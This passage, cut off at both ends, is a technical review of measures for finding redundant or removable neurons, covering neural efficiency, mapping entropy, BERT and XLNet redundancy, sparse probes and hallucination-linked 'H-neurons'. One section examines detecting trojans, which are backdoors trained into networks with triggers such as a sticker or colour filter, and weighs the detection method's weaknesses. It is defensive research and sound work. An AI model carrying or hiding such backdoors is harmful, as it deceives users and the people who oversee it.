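With 6 bits per number and 80% of the weights deleted, the accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 77.0% for the original network. The neural efficiency also stayed fairly stable until very few weights were left. It was about 0.3 in networks with batch normalisation and 0.2 in those without, which were only slightly less accurate. (The number of inputs matters here too. On the 240,000 test jets, no network with these layers could exceed 0.44.)

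Most of the weights were therefore unnecessary, but the efficiency did not reflect this. Deleting a weight does not change the number of neurons in the layer, so it affects the efficiency only if it changes the pattern of activity.

When trained on partly random labels, networks with an L1 penalty on their weights became less efficient as the share of random labels grew. Without the penalty, efficiency hardly fell, but the networks handled the random labels no better and were less accurate before pruning. Networks with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by up to a factor of three. This is evidence against using neural efficiency to predict how well a network of a given design will generalise.

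### Inefficiency per class

Bajcsy, Schaub and Majurski (2020), in *Scientific Calculator for Designing Trojan Detectors in Neural Networks*, developed a related measure to find trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a network. For example, a network might read every stop sign correctly unless it has a yellow sticker on it. The researchers hypothesised that a network needs additional states to encode a trojan and therefore uses its layers more fully. The same measure and experiments appear in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on such attacks.

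The measure is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares an observed distribution q with a reference distribution p:

D = Σ q·log₂(q/p)

Here q is the share of one class's inputs that produce a given state. The reference divides the 2ᴺ possible states equally among the m classes and assumes that each class uses all its states equally often, which gives p = m/2ᴺ. To avoid working out which states belong to which class, the authors add up only the states that occur:

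D̂ = Σ q·log₂(q) − log₂(m/2ᴺ)

This is the same as

D̂ = N − log₂(m) − E_class

where E_class is the entropy of the states for that class. Suppose a layer has eight neurons, there are two classes, and the inputs of one class are spread evenly over 16 states. The inefficiency for this class is then 8 − 1 − 4 = 3 bits. If all its inputs produced the same state, it would be 7. The result can also be negative. With two neurons and two classes, a class that uses three states equally often has an inefficiency of −0.58, which the authors take as a sign that the layer is too small.

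The simplified formula does not depend on whether the classes produce different states. If every input of both classes produces the state 10, each class gets the same inefficiency as when one class always produces 10 and the other always produces 01. But the states separate the classes only in the second case. Bajcsy and colleagues accept this because they assume the networks are well trained.

To look for a trojan, they train one network on clean data and another on data with a trojan, and run both on clean data. For each class and layer, they subtract the trojan network's inefficiency from the clean network's. A positive difference means the trojan network uses the layer more fully for that class.

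They tried this on patterns of blue and orange dots, using networks with six hidden layers of eight neurons. For two trojans of different sizes, the difference was above 0.45 for the blue class and below −0.70 for the orange class in every layer. They interpret this as a sign that the trojan sits among the blue dots and makes the network classify them as orange. The larger trojan was 2.25 times the size of the smaller one, and its differences were 2.2 to 2.4 times as large.

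The measure also changes when there is no trojan. Retraining the same network from different random weights gave inefficiencies with a standard deviation of up to about 0.46, so a difference of 0.45 in one layer could be chance. For a trojan in a spiral pattern of dots, the smallest differences were about 0.03 in size, less than the variation of 0.1 from redrawing the dots. The method also needs a clean network trained for the same task, and someone who wants to check a downloaded model may not have one.

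Reese and colleagues also study much larger networks, which classify traffic signs. They measure how fully a class uses the available states at each of 286 points in a network. In one example, the trigger was a colour filter, which made the images more alike, and several early layers used fewer states for the poisoned images than for clean ones. The direction of the effect therefore seems to depend on the trigger and on which images the analyst uses.

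The study examines four of these networks closely and finds ranges of values in the three poisoned ones that are absent from the clean one. This can't establish how often the method would be right, because there is only one clean network for comparison and the traffic signs differ between networks. The sample size is also a problem. At one point with 64 filters, 2,500 images produced 7.84 million states, of which 5.37 million were different. More than half of the different states must therefore have occurred exactly once, so their true frequencies are unknown.

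The measure did not become one of the programme's main tools for finding trojans. The final report names two main strategies: looking for statistical anomalies in the weights, and working backwards to reconstruct the trigger.

### Choosing neurons by mapping entropy

Unlike the measures so far, the method in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (Mele, Castagna and colleagues, 2026) identifies which neurons to keep. It uses the on/off patterns and needs neither labels nor outgoing weights. Physicists developed the method to simplify models of large molecules.

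Suppose the analyst keeps some neurons of a layer and discards the others. Full patterns that differ only in the discarded neurons become indistinguishable. The method adds up their frequencies and divides the total equally among them, which gives each full pattern φ an estimated frequency p̄(φ). The mapping entropy is the KL divergence between the true and the estimated frequencies:

S = Σ p(φ)·log( p(φ) / p̄(φ) )

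For a given number of neurons, the best subset is the one with the lowest mapping entropy. For example, suppose neurons A and B are active on the same half of the inputs, and neuron C is active on a random tenth of all inputs.

| State of A, B, C | True frequency | Estimate if A and B are kept | Estimate if A and C are kept | Estimate if only C is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
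| 110 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 001 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 111 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mapping entropy in bits | | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |

The method correctly treats B as superfluous when A and C are kept. But it also measures no loss when only C is kept, because A and B divide the inputs into two equal halves and the estimate is right without them. If A separates two equally common classes and C is noise, the method would select C over A. The mapping entropy measures whether the merged patterns had different frequencies, not how much information the discarded neurons carried.

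Small samples are also a problem here. Judging by the low values in the paper, the method counts only patterns that occur in the data. If every input produces a different pattern, all patterns are equally common, and every subset has a mapping entropy of zero.

Mele and colleagues first tested the method on a problem where they knew the right answer. They used a "teacher" network with two hidden neurons to generate targets, and a "student" with ten hidden neurons to imitate it. When they built the student from five exact copies of each teacher neuron, the best subset of two contained one copy of each. In a trained student, whose neurons were only close copies, it contained two copies of the same teacher neuron. The best subset did not contain equal numbers of both until it had four neurons. With five teacher neurons and 25 student neurons, the best subset was first balanced at 15 neurons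 instead of five. Mele and colleagues attribute this to the remaining differences between the copies, which the method tends to preserve. The three-neuron example also suggests this explanation, because rare disagreements between near-copies create patterns of unequal frequency, while losing a neuron that is active half the time may make little difference.

The second test used a network with 30 hidden neurons that separates two kinds of artificial signal. After training, half the neurons respond to a small part of the signal and the other half to a pattern that extends across it, and either half can do the task alone. Early in training, the method selected almost only neurons of the first type. Later, it selected the first type for very small subsets and only the second type for subsets of about ten or more. A neuron in the best subset of five may therefore be missing from the best subset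 of twelve, so the method does not give a single ranking of neurons.

To test whether the chosen neurons were useful, the authors deleted all the others and compared the network's accuracy with that of random subsets of the same size. On the artificial signals, subsets of 8 and 12 neurons chosen by mapping entropy were clearly better than typical random ones. The advantage shrank at 15 and 18 neurons and disappeared at 22. After the deletion, the authors refitted the bias of the output unit, presumably using the labels, because otherwise every reduced network would have had an accuracy close to 50%.

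The third network, also with 30 hidden neurons, had to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart in randomly shifted MNIST images. Chosen subsets of about 3 to 12 neurons performed much better than most random subsets, and often nearly as well as the best of them. All subsets of two neurons did badly, and above about 12 neurons the choice made little difference.

Random subsets are a weak baseline. The paper leaves a comparison with pruning methods that use weights or labels to future work, because those methods have information that its own method deliberately ignores. The test networks also suit a method that ignores outgoing weights, since training changed only the incoming weights and biases, and in the first two tests all outgoing weights within a network were equal. In an ordinary network, some of the neurons the method keeps could have outgoing weights close to zero.

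## When is a neuron redundant, and when can it be removed?

A neuron is redundant if its activation can be reconstructed from other neurons, and removable if deleting it has little effect on the output. Studies of superfluous neurons often measure one of these properties and draw conclusions about the other. Measures based on activity patterns ignore the outgoing weights, so they cannot show whether the rest of the network depends on a neuron.

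### Copies and unused neurons

Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, use simple constructions to show that a neuron can have either property without the other. They start with a narrow network whose last hidden layer has activations u and outgoing weights θ, so its output is θᵀu, the sum of each activation times its weight. They then describe three networks that are twice as wide and give exactly the same output:

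- The activations are [u, u] and the outgoing weights are [θ, 0]. The added neurons are copies that the output ignores, so they are both redundant and removable.
- The activations are [u, v] and the weights are again [θ, 0]. The added neurons v are orthogonal to u and to each other, so no linear combination of the other neurons can reproduce them. They are removable but not redundant.
- The activations are [u, u] and the weights are ½[θ + b, θ − b], where b is a large number. The two halves add up to θᵀu because b cancels. The added neurons are redundant, but deleting one of them changes the output by ½(b − θ)u, with θ and u now standing for that neuron's values.

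With a single original neuron, θ = 2 and b = 100, the added neuron has these properties:

| Added neuron | Weight of original | Weight of added neuron | Redundant | Removable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 2 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Orthogonal | 2 | 0 | no | yes |
| Copy | 51 | −49 | yes | no |

In the last row, the output is 2u with both neurons and 51u without the copy. (If the network has several classes, b has to differ between them. The same b for every class would cancel in the softmax, and deleting the copy would only halve the original neuron's effect on the log-odds.)

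The network in the last row could still do without the copy if someone changed the original's weight from 51 to 2. In general, an analyst can delete a redundant neuron as long as the other neurons' outgoing weights are free to change. Casper and colleagues explain how to find the new weights. Let A be the table of activations, with one row per input, and W the matrix of outgoing weights, so that the next layer receives AW. If A′ contains only the columns of the neurons to be kept, the best new weights are

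W′ = A′⁺AW

where A′⁺ is the left inverse of A′. This is a linear regression of what the next layer used to receive on the activations that remain. Whether a neuron is removable can therefore depend on whether the other weights may change. In this report, as in most ablation studies, they stay fixed.

Their definition of redundancy is also narrower than the one in the first section, because it allows only linear combinations. The second neuron of the "exclusive or" network equals ReLU(h₁ − 1), which is not a linear function of h₁, so it would not count as redundant here.

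A network can be wider than its task requires without containing superfluous neurons of either kind. Suppose each input has N + 1 binary digits, and the first digit always indicates whether the number of ones among the other N is odd. If the label equals the first digit, one hidden neuron is enough. But a network could also compute the label from the other N digits, using 2ᴺ hidden neurons, one for each combination of those digits. It would give the same answers as the smaller network, and none of its neurons would be superfluous.

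### Counting superfluous neurons as networks get wider

Casper and colleagues wanted to know why making image classifiers much wider did not lower their accuracy. They trained the same designs at widths from a quarter to four times the usual width, and counted the removable and redundant neurons.

To measure removability, they set a random share p of the neurons to zero and recorded s(p), the share of test images for which the network's answer stayed the same. The count for a network with n neurons is

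n · (largest p for which s(p) is at least 0.8)

They repeated this with three random selections and kept the highest result. The threshold is lenient, since a network that changes a fifth of its answers may be far less accurate. But random deletion can badly underestimate how many neurons a careful analyst could remove. Even if half the neurons have outgoing weights of zero, a random selection will include neurons the network needs.

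To measure redundancy, they applied principal component analysis to the activations of each layer. If λ₁ to λₙ are the variances of the components, from largest to smallest, the count is n − k, where k is the smallest number for which

(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λₙ) ≥ 0.95

By this rule, 19 of the 24 neurons in the breast-cancer network's last hidden layer are redundant. The rule can also count a neuron as redundant when the other neurons can't reconstruct it. If two independent neurons have standard deviations of 10 and 1, the first accounts for 99% of the variance, so k is 1 and one neuron counts as redundant. With ReLU, rescaling the neurons could change this count without changing the network's output.

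The gain g is the factor by which a count grows when the width doubles. A gain of 2 means the count grows in proportion to the width, which the authors expect for untrained networks. In trained networks, the gain was above 2 for both counts, except for redundancy in one of the two designs trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and removability in one of the designs trained on random labels.

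Even so, the wider networks also had more neurons that could not be removed. If a network with 100 neurons has 20 removable ones, a gain of 2.5 means that a network with 200 neurons has 50. The number of neurons that can't be removed rises from 80 to 150, so most of the added neurons are needed.

Changing only the variance of the random weights at the start of training affected whether networks developed more removable neurons or more redundant ones as they got wider. Networks trained on random labels also developed superfluous neurons, so having many of them is not evidence that a network has learned something that carries over to new images. All these networks are image classifiers or small synthetic examples from before 2020, and none is a language model.

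### Efficiency as unpredictability

Grabovsky and Vanchurin (2022), in *Bio-inspired Machine Learning*, define the efficiency of a neuron by how badly a linear function of the other neurons predicts its activation. They start from the covariance matrix C of the activations, which has eigenvalues λᵢ and eigenvectors v⁽ⁱ⁾ of length one. The efficiency of neuron k is

E′ₖ = minᵢ λᵢ / (vₖ⁽ⁱ⁾)²

Each eigenvector gives a weighted sum of the activations with variance λᵢ. If λᵢ is close to zero, the sum is almost constant, and the analyst can solve for the activation of any neuron with a substantial weight in it. The prediction error for neuron k has variance λᵢ/(vₖ⁽ⁱ⁾)², and the formula uses the eigenvector that makes this variance smallest.

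Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, and the squared weights are all 0.5, so both neurons have an efficiency E′ of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Predicting one neuron from the other by linear regression does slightly better, with an error variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, because regression can combine several eigenvectors. With N neurons, the regression's error variance is always between E′/N and E′.

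Because the measure does not divide by the neuron's own variance, a neuron uncorrelated with all others has an efficiency equal to its variance. If it hardly varies, it gets a low score even though the others cannot predict its variation. Dividing by the variance would distinguish such a neuron from a redundant one.

The paper also uses another definition, which measures a neuron's effect on the neurons that receive its activation:

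Eₖ = Cₖₖ Σᵢ f′ᵢ² wᵢₖ² / Cᵢᵢ

Here wᵢₖ is the weight from neuron k to neuron i, f′ᵢ is the slope of neuron i's non-linear function at its average input, and Cₖₖ and Cᵢᵢ are the variances of the activations of neurons k and i. Each term is roughly the variance that neuron k alone would cause in neuron i, relative to neuron i's actual variance.

E′ measures whether a neuron is redundant, and E measures whether it can be removed. In the network with weights 51 and −49, both neurons have E′ = 0 because they are copies. But E is 51²/2² ≈ 650 for one and 49²/2² ≈ 600 for the other. Values this far above 1 occur only when neurons cancel each other's effects.

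To delete a neuron, Grabovsky and Vanchurin first find an approximate linear relation between the activations, a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … ≈ a₀. They then remove neuron 1 and adjust the weights and biases of every neuron i that received its activation:

w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ − wᵢ₁·aⱼ/a₁

b′ᵢ = bᵢ + wᵢ₁·a₀/a₁

For the two copies, the relation is x₁ − x₂ = 0. Deleting the neuron with weight 51 changes the other weight from −49 to −49 + 51 = 2, and the output is unchanged. When E is small, the neuron is replaced by its average activation. The other weights stay the same, and the bias of each receiving neuron rises by wᵢ₁ times that average.

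They tested this on three networks with two hidden layers, trained to recognise the handwritten digits of MNIST. They deleted each neuron of the first hidden layer in turn and compared its efficiency with the increase in the loss. With both the method based on E′ and the replacement by the average, deleting neurons with a higher efficiency tended to increase the loss more in all three networks. Another method, which identifies neurons by E but reconstructs their activation from other neurons, failed in one of the networks.

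In the network with 20 neurons in this layer, many had an efficiency E below 0.001 after 500 passes through the training data, but only one did after 50,000. A neuron that looks superfluous early in training may therefore become useful later. In a network with 100 neurons in its first hidden layer, deleting inefficient neurons during training and adding new ones next to the most efficient neurons reduced the loss faster than ordinary training.

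They call their numerical results preliminary. They tested neuron deletion only in layers with at most 20 neurons, and did not compare their method with simpler rules, such as deleting the neuron with the smallest outgoing weights.

### Ranking neurons with a logistic regression

E and E′ do not depend on a task, whereas linguistic correlation analysis ranks neurons by how useful they are for predicting a chosen property of a word. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) developed this method for translation and language models. They record the activations for each word and fit a multinomial logistic regression that predicts, for example, the word's part of speech. They chose an elastic net penalty so that the regression would keep groups of correlated neurons as well as single specialised ones.

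The ranking works as follows:

1. For each label, such as "verb", sort the neurons by the absolute value of their coefficients.
2. Take the top neurons that together make up a small percentage of the label's total absolute weight. With coefficients of 5, −3, 1 and 1, the first neuron makes up 50% and the first two make up 80%.
3. Pool the neurons from all labels and put them at the top of the ranking.
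4. Raise the percentage and add the new neurons below the earlier ones, until every neuron has a place.

The authors checked the ranking in two ways. In one test, they kept the fitted regression but set all activations to zero except those of the top or bottom 10% of neurons. In the other, they fitted a new regression to those 10%. These are some of their accuracies for predicting parts of speech, in per cent:

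| Model and language | All neurons | Top 10%, old fit | Bottom 10%, old fit | Top 10%, new fit | Bottom 10%, new fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| Translation, German | 93.6 | 65.9 | 15.7 | 91.4 | 77.1 |
| Language model, English | 92.9 | 54.2 | 18.4 | 85.8 | 62.4 |
| Language model, German | 92.3 | 39.7 | 16.7 | 87.2 | 41.7 |

The lowest-ranked neurons look useless under the old fit, but a new fit on the same neurons reaches 80.6% in the English translation model. Their old coefficients were small because higher-ranked neurons already provided most of the information. Deleting a neuron while the other weights stay fixed differs in the same way from deleting it while they can adapt.

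For comparison, giving each word its most frequent tag is right 91.6% of the time in English and 89.3% in German. A classifier can therefore score high using neurons that identify the word, even if they contain nothing about its role in the sentence. A later section addresses the separate question of whether the network itself uses the top-ranked neurons.

### Redundancy in BERT and XLNet

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues used this ranking to study the language models BERT and XLNet in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020). They report that 85% of the neurons are redundant in general, and that at least 92% are unnecessary for each task they tested.

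In this study, a "neuron" is one coordinate of a layer's output vector. Both models have an embedding layer followed by 12 other layers, and each layer outputs a vector of 768 numbers, so each model has 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons.

The experiments covered 11 tasks. Four are core linguistic tasks that require a label for every word, such as its part of speech. The other seven require a judgement about whole sentences, such as whether a film review is favourable or whether two questions mean the same thing. For the sentence tasks, the researchers first trained the models further on each task and then used the vectors of a special token that represents the whole input.

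To find general redundancy, they clustered the neurons without using any labels:

1. Compute the correlation r between the activations of every pair of neurons, and define their distance as 1 − |r|.
2. Merge the closest clusters step by step, as long as the average distance between their neurons is below a threshold.
3. Pick one neuron at random from each cluster and discard the rest.
4. Fit a logistic regression for each task to the remaining neurons, and compare its accuracy with a regression on all 9,984.

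These are the averages over the 11 tasks. The XLNet neuron counts are recalculated from the results for the individual tasks.

| Threshold | Average \|r\| required | Neurons left, BERT | Accuracy, BERT | Neurons left, XLNet | Accuracy, XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 9,984 | 88.3% | 9,984 | 87.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 4,935 | 88.3% | 5,194 | 88.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2,800 | 88.2% | 3,092 | 88.8% |
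| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1,488 | 88.2% | 1,514 | 88.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1,050 | 86.7% | 1,063 | 87.3% |

At a threshold of 0.7, BERT and XLNet both keep their accuracy with about 15% of their neurons. The share of redundant neurons is the same in both models, 92% on the four word tasks and 81% on the sentence tasks. The paper gives a higher average for XLNet, 92%, but that average covers only the word tasks, so it is not evidence that XLNet is more redundant.

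The 85% also depends on a loose definition of redundancy. With a threshold of 0.7, two clusters can merge when the average correlation between their neurons is only 0.3. At that correlation, one neuron explains 9% of another's variance, so the neuron that is kept can't substitute for the ones removed. It only has to provide enough information for these 11 tasks. If neurons need an average correlation of 0.7 to share a cluster, about half of them are redundant.

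Part of the redundancy probably arises because each layer of these models adds its result to the vector it receives, so a coordinate tends to have similar values in neighbouring layers. About 95% of the clusters at the threshold of 0.3 contain only neurons from the same or neighbouring layers. At a threshold of 0.7, between 789 and 795 neurons remain for BERT's word tasks, hardly more than the 768 coordinates of a single layer. This suggests that many clusters contain the same coordinate at different layers, although the paper does not report whether they do.

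For the task-specific part, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues ranked all 9,984 neurons by linguistic correlation analysis. They then looked for the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that kept at least 97% of the accuracy of the full set:

| Task | Type | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | word | 290 | 280 |
| Semantic tags | word | 330 | 290 |
| Grammatical categories (CCG) | word | 330 | 690 |
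| Phrase boundaries | word | 750 | 660 |
| Favourable or unfavourable review | sentence | 30 | 70 |
| Paraphrase | sentence | 190 | 170 |
| Inference (MNLI) | sentence | 30 | 90 |
| Question answering (QNLI) | sentence | 40 | 20 |
| Duplicate questions | sentence | 10 | 20 |
| Entailment (RTE) | sentence | 320 | 400 |
| Similarity of meaning | sentence | 290 | 300 |

The largest of these sets has 750 neurons, or 7.5% of the total. Accuracy drops slightly. For BERT's word tasks, the average fell from 93.1% to 91.9%, so errors rose by about a sixth.

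On average, the word tasks need 425 neurons in BERT and 480 in XLNet, while the sentence tasks need 130 and 152. The authors suggest that the model has to store knowledge about every word for word tasks, but condenses the input into a few high-level features for sentence tasks.

The difference between word and sentence tasks may have other explanations. The word tasks have between 22 and 1,272 labels, while nearly all the sentence tasks have two or three. The models were also trained further only on the sentence tasks, and the amount of that training seems to matter. The four sentence tasks with 67,000 or more training examples need between 10 and 90 neurons, while the three with fewer than 6,000 need between 170 and 400, about as many as some of the word tasks. So the difference may depend more on how thoroughly the model learned the task than on language.

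Word-level tasks need more neurons than sentence-level tasks, but more layers are redundant for them. Eleven of BERT's 13 layers each predict parts of speech almost as well as all layers together, but no single layer does so for entailment. Information about words is available in most layers, whereas the answer to a sentence-level task appears only near the end of the network.

### Unnecessary for a task, unnecessary to the network

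Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues count a neuron as redundant for a task if the task's classifier does not need it. This includes neurons that duplicate others and neurons that are irrelevant to the task. For example, a neuron that responds to the past tense may be useless for recognising duplicate questions, even if no other neuron contains the same information. The 9,974 neurons that BERT's classifier for duplicate questions does not need are therefore not redundant in the network, and other tasks need some of them.

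The study removed neurons only from the input of a classifier. BERT still computed all of them, and each layer still received the full vector from the layer before. Deleting a coordinate in layer 5 would change everything from layer 6 onwards, including neurons that the classifier keeps. The study did not test the effect of such a deletion, so its 85% and 92% figures don't measure how much of BERT could be deleted.

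One proposed way to save computation starts by choosing the lowest layer that is accurate enough for the task. The layers above it can be cut safely because no earlier layer depends on them. For parts of speech, BERT needs only the embedding layer and two more, which reduces the number of parameters in use from 110 million to 37 million. Clustering and ranking then reduce the classifier's input from 2,304 neurons to 300, and accuracy falls from 95.2% to 93.9%. Selecting neurons this way saves time in the classifier but not in the language model itself. Over the four word tasks, cutting the upper layers made BERT 2.8 times as fast and XLNet 6.2 times as fast.

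### A smallest set is one of many

The paper reports one minimal set of neurons for each task, but there can be many others. Suppose a task needs ten pieces of information, and each is available from four nearly identical neurons. Any choice of one neuron per piece works, which gives 4¹⁰ sets, more than a million. Each set has ten neurons, and some pairs of sets have no neurons in common.

The sets in the table may not be the smallest possible, because the search considered only the top neurons in a single ranking, apparently in steps of ten. Checking every set of ten among the 9,984 neurons would mean fitting about 10³³ regressions.

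A very small set of selected neurons can therefore be a sign of high redundancy. If further training has made hundreds of neurons in BERT's last layers respond to whether two questions match, any handful of them may be enough, not just the ten ranked highest. An analyst could test this by deleting the selected neurons from the table of activations and repeating the whole procedure. If the next set predicts almost as well, the first was one of many. Refitting the regressions on the bottom 10% of neurons in the translation model was a version of this test, and it recovered most of the accuracy.

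### Current language models

Recent studies of larger models also find correlated neurons and sets of neurons that are not unique. Most of these studies examine the hidden neurons inside a layer rather than the coordinates of its output vector. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, an L1-penalised regression selected 22 neurons in the language model Gemma 3 4B. The paper reports that 19 of them had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one other neuron.

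Similar evidence exists for attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) used linear regression to predict each head's activations from those of a few others in Llama-3.1 8B and two other models. Predictions from five other heads explained up to 76% of the variance on average. This is redundancy in the sense of Grabovsky and Vanchurin's E′, though a substantial share of the variance remains unexplained.

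Small groups of neurons can also be enough for a particular behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a language model made verbs agree with their subjects. Unlike the BERT study, it measured the effect on the model's own output. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in models from three families, and its results agree with earlier evidence that several groups can be sufficient for the same answer.

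The most detailed example is a group of six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Shilov, Fel and colleagues found the group by looking for neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions (*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, 2026). After the word "an", these neurons make the model favour words that begin with a vowel. They are in six different layers, which have 86,016 neurons in total.

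To see how the effects of the six neurons combine, the researchers switched off nearly all other neurons in those layers and tested all 64 on/off combinations of the six on 100 prompts. They measured the KL divergence between the model's normal next-word prediction and its prediction with neurons switched off, where zero means no change.

| Neurons of the group that remain | KL divergence |
|---|---|
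| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect on its own, yet deleting it from the full group changes almost nothing. An analyst who deleted one neuron at a time would conclude that all six can be removed, although the model needs the group. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". Their experiment shows that the neurons' effects can replace one another, but they did not test whether the six activations predict each other, so the neurons may not be redundant in the sense used so far.

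Deleting neurons one at a time can also overstate their importance. In the network with weights 51 and −49, deleting either neuron changes the output by about 50u, but deleting both changes it by only 2u. Whether a neuron can be removed therefore depends on which others are removed with it, and adding the sizes of the single-neuron changes does not give the size of the combined change.

Not every group has spare neurons. In the same model, deleting a single neuron from another group, one that copies a name from earlier in the text, raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. It is unclear how typical either group is. The groups the method found could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. None of these studies estimates what share of all neurons in a current language model is redundant or removable.

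## Can a regression find the few neurons that predict a language model's behaviour?

Language models have hundreds of thousands of hidden neurons, many of which overlap, but several studies report that a handful of neurons, or just one, is enough to predict what a model will do or what kind of text it is processing. The most discussed recent example concerns hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. Later studies confirm that a few neurons can predict false answers, but the selected neurons change from run to run, and there is little evidence that they cause the errors.

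### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model had one layer of 4,096 units and learned only to predict the next byte of text, which is roughly the next character. The training data had no labels marking reviews as favourable or unfavourable.

The researchers then ran labelled reviews through the finished model, recorded the values of its 4,096 units at the end of each review, and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the review was favourable. With very few labelled reviews, an L1 penalty worked better than an L2 penalty. They took this as a sign that most units were irrelevant to the task. When they compared how much each unit contributed, they found one whose values formed two clearly separate groups, one for favourable reviews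 and one for unfavourable.

A single threshold on this unit correctly classified 92.30% of test reviews from the film site IMDB. A regression on all 4,096 units reached 92.88%, only 0.58 percentage points higher. This unit alone was therefore nearly sufficient, although other units may have carried the same information.

Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's value at 1 or −1 while the model generated reviews. The text was mostly favourable at 1 and mostly unfavourable at −1, although some negative reviews still contained positive sentences. So the unit influenced the model's output as well as predicting a label.

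### Probes with at most k neurons

An L1 penalty limits the number of neurons only indirectly, through its strength. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) set the limit directly in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* by using a k-sparse probe, a linear classifier with at most k non-zero coefficients. With k = 1, the probe finds the single neuron that best predicts a property of the text.

Choosing the neurons is difficult because a layer with 4,096 neurons has about 11 billion sets of three. The researchers first discarded neurons whose average activation differed little between the two classes. For small k, they used an algorithm guaranteed to find the best set among the remaining neurons. For larger k, they fitted a probe to many neurons, kept those with the largest coefficients, and repeated this with fewer and fewer neurons. In both cases, they fitted a new logistic regression to the final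 set.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested more than 100 properties in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some properties seemed to have a dedicated neuron. For example, individual neurons were active almost only on French text. Setting one such neuron to zero raised the smallest model's loss on French text by 8%. Doing the same in the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons instead of 12,000, raised the loss by only 0.2%. A neuron in a large model can therefore detect French well and still have little effect on the model's predictions.

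Other properties had no dedicated neuron. Several neurons responded to the phrase "social security" but also to many unrelated phrases. Summing the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from all other word combinations, because the three responded to different unrelated phrases. A neuron can therefore have a large coefficient in a probe for this phrase without being specific to it.

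The choice of comparison texts can also make a neuron's score misleading. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F-score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity. The rest came from section headings, which were rare among the randomly chosen comparison texts.

Gurnee and colleagues warn that searching for the smallest set of neurons can miss important ones that are redundant in the data. They recommend checking for these by removing the selected neurons and searching again, as in the BERT example.

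### How to select "H-neurons"

Gao and colleagues looked for neurons that contribute more when a model gives a false answer than when it gives a correct one, and called them H-neurons. They proceeded as follows:

1. *Choose the questions.* They put each trivia question to the model ten times, with some randomness in the answers. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered falsely without declining to answer.
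2. *Find the answer in the text.* Another language model, GPT-4o, marked the tokens (words or parts of words) that stated the answer, as opposed to filler such as "The answer is".
3. *Measure contributions.* For each neuron, they computed its contribution to its layer's output at every token. They averaged this separately over the answer tokens and all other tokens, so each response produced two rows of data.
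4. *Label the rows.* A row got the label 1 only if it described the answer tokens of a false answer. Answer tokens of correct answers got 0, and so did all non-answer tokens. With one response per question, this makes 1,000 ones and 3,000 zeros.
5. *Fit the regression.* They fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to all neurons at once. The neurons with positive coefficients are the H-neurons.

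Filler tokens get the label 0 so that the regression doesn't select neurons that are active throughout a false response. Including correct answers keeps it from selecting neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact.

The measure of contribution, called CETT, compares the vector that one neuron adds with the output of the whole layer:

CETTⱼ = |zⱼ|·‖wⱼ‖ / ‖h‖

Here zⱼ is the activation of neuron j, wⱼ is the vector of its outgoing weights, and h is the sum of the vectors zⱼwⱼ over all neurons in the layer. The double bars stand for the length of a vector. A neuron with a large activation but tiny outgoing weights therefore gets a low CETT value. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change its CETT, so the measure avoids the arbitrary scale of raw activations.

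The CETT values in a layer don't have to add up to 1, so CETT is not a true share. Suppose a layer has two neurons that add the vectors (3, 0) and (−2, 0). The output is (1, 0), and the neurons have CETT values of 3 and 2. CETT also ignores the sign of the activation, so a neuron gets the same value whether it pushes the output in one direction or the opposite one.

The paper's description has two inconsistencies. The formula for the labels gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to false ones, while the text describes the reverse. The formula is probably the mistake, because the rest of the paper treats positive coefficients as signs of a false answer. The paper also defines H-neurons as those with non-zero coefficients in one place and those with positive coefficients in another. Neurons with negative coefficients, which contribute more to correct answers or to filler, count as H-neurons only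 under the broader definition.

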